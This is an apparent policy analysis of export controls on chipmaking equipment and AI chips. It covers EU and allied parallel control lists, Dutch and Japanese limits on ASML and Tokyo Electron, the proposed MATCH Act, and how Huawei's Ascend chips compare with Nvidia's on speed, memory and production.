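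Goods move freely between EU member states. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's trade chief, pointed out that a company could therefore move an item controlled in one country to another with weaker rules and export it from there. EU law partly addresses this. Member states notify the Commission of their national control lists, and each of the other members can then choose whether to require licenses for the same items. The Commission published an updated compilation of these lists in July 2026, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reported.

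The Commission then put the blocked items on the common list, although Wassenaar had not adopted the controls. It may amend Annex I to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the supplier regimes. Until then, those commitments had generally been decisions of the regimes themselves. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement," to control additional items. The Commission treated these commitments as sufficient and updated the list on 8 September 2025, and the new version took effect in mid-November. The additions covered quantum technologies, semiconductors, advanced computing, high-temperature coatings and additive manufacturing, according to Agence Europe's *EU updates its list of dual-use items subject to export controls* (2025).

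The Commission used the same method in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported additions including equipment for inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks, tools for cleaning single wafers and some advanced computing chips. The table gives the main parallel lists, with 2024 dates from CSIS.

| Date | Government | Technologies named |
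|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, advanced transistor technology, additive manufacturing |
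| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union | Quantum technologies, semiconductors, advanced computing, additive manufacturing, high-temperature coatings |
| 20 November 2026 | European Union | More chipmaking and testing equipment, some advanced computing chips |

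### How well the parallel lists work

The parallel lists are faster than Wassenaar, where the same proposals might have waited indefinitely. Six governments acted within about seven months. The EU did not have uniform rules until November 2025, 21 months after the French controls. All 27 members still had to agree, so a single government could perhaps have blocked an item there too, although no EU member is in Russia's position at Wassenaar of being at war with a country that other members are arming.

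A common EU list also makes it harder to pressure one government at a time. The Netherlands had faced American demands over ASML alone, and the Commission wants to spare member states that isolation, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. The earlier model suggests that a target will punish whichever member gains least from joint denial. Under a common list, that member cannot lift the control on its own, but it still decides its own licenses and could be pressured to approve them.

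Coverage remains uneven. CSIS's summaries list additive manufacturing under the British and American measures but not the Canadian or Japanese ones, and they list scanning electron microscopes only under Japan's. Some of these gaps may reflect short summaries or items already covered by older controls. Others are real, and a buyer needs only one capable supplier in a country without a matching rule. Countries that copy Wassenaar's list, such as Singapore, do not automatically control the items that its members control separately. Japan's trade ministry proposed in April 2024 to work on export controls with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, which are all outside the arrangement.

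The lack of shared information about refusals is a more serious weakness. Wassenaar's reporting duties apply only to items on its own lists, so they do not cover a quantum computer that only national lists control. If Canada refuses to sell one, no Wassenaar rule requires it to tell Japan, or requires Japan to report approving the same order. Allies can still exchange this information privately, and EU members have their own channels. But a government that withholds has less assurance that its partners are doing the same, which is what a wavering supplier like country B in the model needs most. These controls also lack common enforcement, as CoCom did and Wassenaar still does.

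The parallel lists bypass Wassenaar but also depend on it, because it still gives technical officials a place to discuss the same proposals. Bromley and Maletta argue that it remains useful, and cite the failure of alternative regimes to gain support as evidence. American participation has become less certain. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut staff contacts with foreign governments. If American experts take less part in the discussions, allied lists are more likely to diverge from the American one, and the license exception is available only to countries whose controls match.

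## Chipmaking equipment and the Dutch and Japanese role

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan began coordinating outside Wassenaar in 2023, a year before most of the parallel lists, starting with the machines that make advanced chips. Together they can cut off most of the supply of the best tools, which should make this the easiest case for allied control. But Chinese chipmakers have bought large numbers of them and kept them running, mostly within the rules.

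### From one blocked order to a three-country understanding

The first success was blocking SMIC's 2018 order for one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The Trump administration began working with the Dutch government that year to keep such machines out of China, according to *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the sale at the last minute in 2019, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) from the Dutch technology news site IO+. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Conditions were unusually favorable because only ASML made the machine, it was already on the Wassenaar control list, and no Chinese company owned one.

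In October 2022 the United States imposed controls on a much wider range of tools without waiting for its partners. American toolmakers could no longer freely supply or service China's advanced chip factories, known as fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron faced no equivalent rules at home. In the three-supplier model, A had withheld on its own and hoped B would follow. Moving first had the advantage of showing allies that Washington would accept losses of its own. But American firms bore those losses whether or not the allies joined, and the firms have complained about unequal rules ever since.

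Japan and the Netherlands partly followed the American controls. In early 2023 the three governments reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment but published no text, so the main public evidence of its terms is the rules that each then adopted. Japan required licenses for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. Both countries kept the right to decide their own licenses, and neither adopted a counterpart to the American controls on services.

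Japan's rules took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules eleven months after. The governments spent about half of that time reaching an agreement and the rest putting it into force.

### What Chinese chipmakers bought

Lind and Mastanduno noted that the delay gave Chinese companies time to buy equipment they expected to lose access to. Such purchases weaken controls for a long time because a machine can make chips for years, whereas CNAS notes that the chips themselves need replacing every few years.

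But most of the known purchases of DUV machines came after the Dutch controls took effect, so the delay cannot explain them. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 machines are now thought to be running in Chinese fabs. Many of these sales must have involved models that the Dutch rules left uncontrolled or exports that the Dutch government approved. The article also reports that two memory chipmakers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

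A House of Representatives committee found that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, or 39 percent of the main toolmakers' global revenue, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. ASML expects that share to fall to around 20 percent in 2026. It could fall because customers who have already stocked up buy less, or because ASML's sales grow faster elsewhere.

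Backfill, in which Dutch and Japanese firms take over business that American firms have lost, does not fully explain these numbers. No American company makes comparable lithography machines, so ASML had no sales by an American rival to replace. Tokyo Electron is better placed to backfill, because it competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in deposition and etching tools. But American toolmakers also kept selling a great deal to China, where companies could still order American tools for fabs that the controls did not cover. If China's share of ASML's revenue was about the same in 2024 as in 2025, its share at the other main suppliers, most of them American, must have averaged more than 39 percent.

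Industry totals could hide backfill at the advanced fabs, where American firms faced the tightest restrictions. Allied companies have kept an advantage there because they may still maintain machines they have already sold.

### Older machines, relocated tools and servicing

The 2023 Dutch controls left some DUV machines unrestricted because those machines were less advanced. Chinese engineers found they could make advanced chips on older equipment by exposing the same wafer several times. This costs more and produces fewer working chips, but IO+ reports that Huawei makes its Ascend AI chips this way.

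The most capable DUV machines are immersion machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. An analyst quoted by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, said that once older immersion machines are in a country, it is hard to prevent their use for chips as advanced as 14 nanometers. That is below the 16-nanometer line where the original American controls on logic chips began. A control based on a machine's rated performance can therefore fail to account for what its owner can do with it.

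Equipment licensed for an approved fab can also end up in an unapproved one. Supporters of tighter rules argue that Chinese companies buy equipment for older facilities and later move it to more advanced ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports. The American Entity List does not fully solve this. Officials have to evaluate a listed company's subsidiaries and affiliates case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, so a new subsidiary may escape the restrictions for a time. The Netherlands has no equivalent list, so it has to judge each buyer when a company applies to export a controlled machine.

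The largest remaining gap is servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. According to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, both companies may still service advanced tools in fabs known to make advanced chips, including tools they could no longer sell there, while American toolmakers may not. This gap is harder to close because Dutch and Japanese controls on services cover only those related to weapons of mass destruction. Both governments can require licenses for spare parts, but they have little power over an engineer's work.

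Experts disagree about how much damage a ban on servicing would do. IO+ reports that yields, the share of chips that work, would fall within 12 to 18 months. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, argues that Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years.

ChinaTalk is more doubtful about a servicing ban. Many of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese citizens hired in China, and they could keep doing this work for the fabs or for local contractors. Parts would be harder to replace. DUV machines periodically need new lasers, which come mainly from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply some of these lasers, and unauthorized suppliers already sell copies of other parts. China is close to the frontier in etching and deposition tools but far behind in lithography,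 so a servicing ban would probably hurt its lithography most.

American toolmakers have already lost the right to service their machines in advanced Chinese fabs, and those fabs are still producing chips. This is a reason to doubt the more dramatic forecasts about the effects of ending service, though it is weaker evidence about lithography machines, which are harder to maintain and have no good Chinese substitute.

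### How an American rule reaches a Dutch machine

Washington can claim the right to license the sale of a DUV machine that ASML assembles in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, and sells to a fab in Shanghai, even though the machine never enters the United States and the seller, the buyer and the exporting government are all foreign. It can count the machine's controlled American parts under the de minimis rule, or it can apply the foreign direct product rule to the technology behind the machine or the chips inside it. For the tools that the December 2024 version of the foreign direct product rule covers, almost any chip inside the machine is enough to support the claim.

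If a company ignored the rule, the United States could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, as ChinaTalk explains. Losing American technology is probably the strongest threat against a toolmaker such as ASML, which cannot easily replace every American part and program it uses, whatever the Dutch government thinks of the rule.

The December 2024 rule also exempted exports from countries that Washington expected to adopt similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption let allied governments present the controls as their own decisions, which mattered after the pipeline dispute of 1982. It also gave them a reason to act, since a country that failed to adopt controls might lose the exemption, and its exporters would then need licenses from Washington.

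The bargain was weak because the United States granted the exemption while it only expected the allies to match the rest of its controls. It could enforce the bargain only by threatening to withdraw the exemption, and that threat was not very credible while Washington was uncertain about its own policy. According to ChinaTalk, the government has made no substantive update to its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since that rule, and the Trump administration has considered loosening them. The allies still permitted servicing in 2026.

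### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties responded on 2 April 2026 with the MATCH Act. The bill would replace an open-ended threat with a 150-day deadline for allies to match American controls. If they missed it, the U.S. government would have to apply its own controls to their equipment. The table follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) as introduced.

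| Time after enactment | What the government must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start talks with allied supplier countries |
| 60 days | List the equipment and Chinese facilities to control |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks, including possible incentives for allies |
| 150 days | Certify that allies have matched the controls, or issue US controls on their equipment |
| 240 days | Reach the latest possible deadline, if officials grant the one-time waiver |
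| 5 years | The act expires |

The 90-day waiver is available only if allies are taking concrete steps to adopt the controls and officials report on what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Even with the waiver, the allies would have eight months, less time than either Japan or the Netherlands took to follow the American rules of 2022. They would also have to adopt a wider set of controls from the start, and the Netherlands might have to change its law on services. The deadline also makes stockpiling more attractive, since Chinese buyers know roughly when sales will stop.

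Under the original bill, allies would have to refuse exports of the listed equipment to anywhere in China, and refuse to supply or service a broader range of items at advanced Chinese fabs and at facilities connected to named companies. The countrywide ban would exempt existing fabs in China owned by companies from outside China and the other "countries of concern".

If an ally missed the deadline, American officials could claim jurisdiction over its finished machines. This would cover any foreign-made item that contained any controlled American content, or a chip that American technology had presumably helped to make. Alternatively, they could restrict how foreign toolmakers used essential components already under American control. For example, Washington might let ASML buy an American component on condition that ASML did not put it into a machine for China. If an ally later matched the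 controls, Washington could lift the American ones, but would have to reimpose them if the ally then weakened its rules.

The bill also contains its own test of foreign availability. Officials would generally list a tool only if no country of concern made it in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This resembles the quantity and quality tests in Part 768 but is stricter in two ways. It counts only production in China and other countries of concern, since the bill is meant to stop allied supply. It is also based on conditions on the date the act becomes law, so a Chinese machine that became competitive a year later would not by itself remove controls on the equivalent Dutch machine. The bill names some tools, including all immersion DUV machines, that officials would have to list regardless of the test.

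Two weeks after the bill's introduction, its sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, offered a narrower version. Freifeld of Reuters, who saw the draft, wrote that it dropped many restrictions, including a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make. It kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines and the ban on foreign firms selling to CXMT, YMTC and SMIC for facilities that Washington had barred from using American tools.

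The terms on servicing changed most. The original bill required allies to refuse all servicing at the covered facilities. The April draft required a license but no longer told officials to deny applications, so a company might still be able to repair a machine if licensing officials approved it. Several later press reports, including one from 7 December, describe the bill as an outright ban on servicing, which fits the original version better than the April draft.

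The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The same day, it voted 44 to 0 for a separate bill on coordinating semiconductor supply chains with other countries. All 44 members could support cooperation in principle, but some opposed the amended bill's way of achieving it.

By July, senators planned to attach the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Support grew in November after reports of suspected Chinese espionage connected with Nvidia. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for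 Defense Bill* (2026).

The bill's prospects then became less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and needed changes before Congress could approve it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). If lawmakers could not agree on those changes in time, they might leave it out of the defense bill and return to it in 2027.

### The case for the bill and the objections

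The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that restricting equipment is the most effective way to constrain China's chip industry. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to for years. This is an overstatement, since China already makes some tools and has large stocks of foreign ones. The claim is more plausible for lithography than for chipmaking as a whole.

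The MATCH Act's sponsors also argue that the current arrangement is unfair, because American companies gave up business on the assumption that allies would do the same, while allied firms have continued to earn money from servicing. ChinaTalk estimates that servicing provides up to 25 percent of a company's income. A law would also be harder for a president to trade away in talks with Beijing. In the three-supplier model this could help, because B withholds only if it is confident that A will too. The Act would make American equipment controls more dependable, but much of the allies' doubt concerns AI chips, which Washington has continued to license for China.

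Dutch officials object mainly to the United States making decisions about Dutch exports. In *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners." The Dutch government prefers to decide on exports case by case. In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby in Washington. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

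Part of the objection is that Washington wants Dutch and Japanese companies to give up Chinese revenue while it allows Nvidia to sell some advanced chips in China. CNAS, which supports the bill, accepts that this is a difficult request and recommends that the United States also tighten its own chip controls. Britain made a similar complaint about American wheat sales to the Soviet Union during the pipeline dispute.

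ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that restrictions will make China develop its own machines faster. Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the restrictions, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry in any case and eventually push ASML out of the market. CNAS says Chinese engineers already learn from installing and servicing foreign tools.

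The evidence does not settle this argument. China made domestic chipmaking a national goal in 2015, years before the American controls, so it would probably be trying to replace ASML even if sales were unrestricted, but CNAS acknowledges that the controls have intensified those efforts. ASML's stronger point is that a captive Chinese market would give local toolmakers customers and revenue they now have to compete for. That would matter most in etching and deposition, where they are already close, and much less in lithography, where they have further to go.

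The costs to ASML are easier to estimate, though reports differ widely. IO+ puts ASML's revenue from servicing in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. According to IO+, Dassen estimated that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or about €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion based on 2025 revenue. That is several times the usual figure for servicing, so the estimate may include lost sales of machines, since few customers would buy one that nobody could maintain. In early December, the investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because of the bill, according to Darroch (2026) in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*.

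Some of these losses might be temporary. An analyst quoted by DIGITIMES expects memory makers such as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to buy more equipment over the next two to three years because AI data centers have caused shortages. A toolmaker that can sell its whole output elsewhere loses little by refusing Chinese orders. In the model's terms, strong demand temporarily lowers p, the profit that a country gives up by withholding. Allies would therefore lose relatively little at first by tightening controls in 2026, but they would lose more when demand fell.

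### China's pressure on allies

A country that joins the controls may face retaliation as well as lost sales. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its equipment rules, China announced license requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The timing does not prove that China was retaliating for the Dutch or Japanese rules, because they were the latest steps in a longer dispute. But the announcement reminded both countries that their industries depended on Chinese materials.

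Japan came under more direct pressure in February 2026, when China restricted exports of dual-use goods to a group of Japanese firms. Beijing linked the restrictions to Japan's military buildup, not to chipmaking equipment. They are therefore weak evidence of how China retaliated against Japan for joining the 2023 controls, but good evidence of how it might respond if Japan tightened them further. In deciding whether to stop Tokyo Electron from servicing Chinese fabs, Japan has to consider its whole relationship with Beijing, including disputes unrelated to chips.

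China has also increased the pressure on companies by adopting decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. According to IO+, Washington could then punish ASML if it serviced its machines in China, and Beijing could punish it if it did not. Even if the Netherlands also told ASML to ignore the American rule, as European governments told their companies in 1982, ASML might still comply, because losing American technology could threaten its whole business and China accounts for only a fifth to a third of its revenue.

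Chinese officials describe the MATCH Act as coercion of other countries. After the July plan to add it to the defense bill, Beijing denounced the American restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Some supporters of the bill hope that a law from Congress would provoke less retaliation than a decision by the president, since the White House could tell Beijing that it had no choice. ChinaTalk raises this possibility but accepts that China may not care which branch of government was responsible. Allied governments could not make the same argument, because under the bill they would be adopting the controls themselves.

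### Threats and agreement

The United States applied pressure at every step, so this history does not allow a clean comparison between threats and voluntary cooperation. The Netherlands blocked the EUV sale under heavy pressure in 2019, and the 2023 rules followed a unilateral American move, but in both cases Dutch officials made the final decision under Dutch law. The EUV ban has held for seven years, and the Dutch government still defends its right to set such controls. The allies have agreed more slowly, and to less, than Washington wanted, particularly on older machines and servicing, where their firms had the most to lose.

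The MATCH Act has not yet become law, so its only effects so far have come from the threat of compulsion. Dutch ministers have travelled to Washington repeatedly in response. In June the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, partly in the hope of persuading Congress that further restrictions were unnecessary, as Darroch reports. That was a concession of sorts, but it did not lead ASML to stop servicing any machines. The threat has also led the Dutch government to commit publicly to resisting, which will make it harder for the government to adopt the same controls voluntarily.

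ChinaTalk gives several reasons why using the foreign direct product rule might go better than the 1982 pipeline ban. Washington has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and both governments have implicitly accepted the rule's use against smuggling. The dispute also threatens the profits of a few companies, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply. These distinctions are reasonable, but Dutch leaders may not accept the last distinction, since ASML is their country's largest company and Europe's main source of leverage in the chip industry.

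The two sides may be closer on servicing than their public statements suggest. The April draft would require licenses without dictating whether they are granted, and the Dutch government already favors case-by-case licensing. A Dutch license requirement for parts and software updates could cover much of what the bill targets, if Dutch officials were willing to refuse some applications. The countrywide restriction on immersion machines would be harder to settle this way because it leaves no room for case-by-case decisions.

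## AI chips and the dispute over Chinese substitutes

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The formal foreign availability procedure does not cover AI chips, but its tests of source, quality and quantity still help sort the evidence about them.

In late 2026, whether Huawei's chips are good enough to replace Nvidia's depends on the Nvidia chip. Huawei's newest Ascend is faster than the H20, the weakest chip in the dispute, but about half as fast as the H200 and about a fifth as fast as a chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Huawei's bigger problem is quantity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

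### Speed, memory and software

Analysts often measure chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would do the same number of calculations per second. They also compare memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Reading a prompt depends mainly on calculating speed, while writing the answer depends more on bandwidth because the chip has to reread the model's weights repeatedly.

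| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 0.5 | 4.0 |

These are theoretical peak rates. The Huawei and Blackwell figures come from Epoch AI, including its study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The H20's speed follows from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the H200 is almost six times as powerful.

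By this measure the 950 is slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Epoch AI attributes this to the switch from TSMC in Taiwan, which reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC for the 950. Large pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect on SMIC's less mature process, so Huawei shrank each chip's two pieces from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters, accepting a slower chip to get more working ones.

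An exporter could make a fair case that China has a substitute for the H20. The 950DT has the same bandwidth and about three times the speed, and even the 910C was much faster than the H20, though it had less bandwidth. The H200 is harder to replace, since it has twice the speed of the 950DT and a fifth more bandwidth. Blackwell is about five times as fast as the 950DT in the table, and almost seven times as fast in the low-precision arithmetic that new AI chips are built for.

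Huawei's lower prices narrow the gap for some uses. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip delivers 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei competes better in running models than in training them. Huawei also connects more chips into one fast network, with 384 in its current system against 72 in Nvidia's. A version with 8,192 chips is due by the end of the year, but data will move more slowly between distant parts of it.

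Claims about the next generation of Chinese chips need caution. The Institute for Progress expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Another Chinese designer, Iluvatar CoreX, reports that its Tiangai 300 already beats the H200 on selected metrics (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026), but the company's own benchmarks are weak evidence of how the chip performs for customers.

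The evidence has changed most on software. Developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer and harder to use. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

By December 2026 DeepSeek was serving substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, half of requests got the start of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second. Most of the input was already cached, which makes the system look faster than it would with new input. DeepSeek published the code, so other companies can use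 it.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) say Huawei's software ecosystem is already mature. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Before DeepSeek released its code, Epoch AI thought Huawei's CANN software was still years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

The two views are easier to reconcile if serving and training are considered separately. DeepSeek's traffic is good evidence that a very skilled team can run a finished model on Ascend chips, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary company could train a new one on them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines whether this and several other claims are plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, the software gap in training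 is closing too.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is far wider. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to about 23 million.

Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on where the memory for each chip would come from.

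| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Korean HBM stockpiled in 2024, and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chips that use foreign HBM supply about two-fifths of the year's computing power, and most of them rely on a stockpile that will probably run out in 2026. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before the American controls of December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. The delay between planning and enforcing the controls therefore helped Huawei for two years, much as stockpiled machines helped China's chipmakers.

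Huawei's behavior fits this account. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December the company presented the Ascend 960DT to prospective customers and asked them to supply their own HBM. Huawei researchers are due to describe a custom memory design in a conference paper in February, but the paper would not show that a factory can produce the memory in volume.

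Fabrication limits the quality of Chinese AI chips more than their quantity. Without ASML's most advanced machines, SMIC packs about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of it went to Ascend, Huawei could get tens of millions of processor dies a year.

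That figure explains much of the disagreement over Huawei's potential. An analyst who counts processor dies can conclude that Huawei is close to meeting China's demand, but each Ascend needs two dies and enough memory to support them. Estimates of total computing power are lower and closer together. The Institute for Progress put Chinese output at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei at 5 percent of Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei is growing, because Nvidia is growing faster.

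Forecasts past 2026 depend on how fast Chinese companies can make HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That is probably too low, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR that use other memory. In an optimistic case for 2030, with an 18-fold increase in the wafers China devotes to HBM, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

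A single data center gives a partial check on these numbers. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, using satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and chip sales records to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

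Horinger is among the largest AI sites in China, and only two others that Cottier and Bye reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger had used about 11 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. The 11 percent estimate comes from the same organization as the production figures and uses its sales data, so it does not confirm them independently. But it does show how little of Huawei's output is left for other buyers after a few large projects take their share.

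### How much supply counts as enough

China's demand for AI chips exceeds what Huawei can deliver, as the company admitted in September. Epoch AI reports that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. A shortage of data centers does not seem to be the reason. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States, although much of it was not built for AI.

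Under the formal test, though, only the Chinese military's needs count. Those needs are hard to estimate, but a few sites the size of Horinger might cover them. If so, AI chips may already be available in sufficient quantity, and the control would fail the test.

American policy has the wider purpose of limiting how much computing power China as a whole can use to train and run advanced AI. Huawei's supply falls far short by that standard. There is good reason to doubt that the old procedure would suit AI chips, even if Congress extended it to them, because the result would depend almost entirely on whose needs officials count.

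The test's rule about sources is also awkward to apply. It excludes smuggled goods, and a teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere could violate US rules, on the theory that Huawei had made them with American technology. Washington could therefore claim that no Ascend chip comes from outside its jurisdiction. But that claim cannot stop a sale between two companies in China, so an honest test would still count the chips as available.

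### From the H20 to the Blackwell bill

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American limits. It is much slower than Nvidia's best chips but has plenty of bandwidth. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argued for restricting it, partly because DeepSeek had trained its V3 and R1 models largely on the H20 and a related chip, the H800. The US government began requiring licenses to export it in April 2025. Nvidia then sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

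Washington reversed course in August and began to grant licenses. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators then barred purchases of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. This complicates any test of availability, because Chinese companies may turn down the H20 to comply with Beijing's industrial policy, even if Ascends are not as good.

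American officials also considered allowing China to buy a weaker version of the Blackwell chip. The Institute for Progress calculated that a version with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent would have 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20. In January 2026 the government chose to license the H200 instead. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so the million or so H200s that the policy could have allowed would have provided slightly more computing power than Huawei's AI chip output for the year.

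Sales on that scale do not appear to have happened. The Institute for Progress counted 250,000 H200s made for China and noted reports that Nvidia had moved production capacity to its newer Rubin chips to meet American demand. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter. Beijing's discouragement and better prices elsewhere may both have held sales down.

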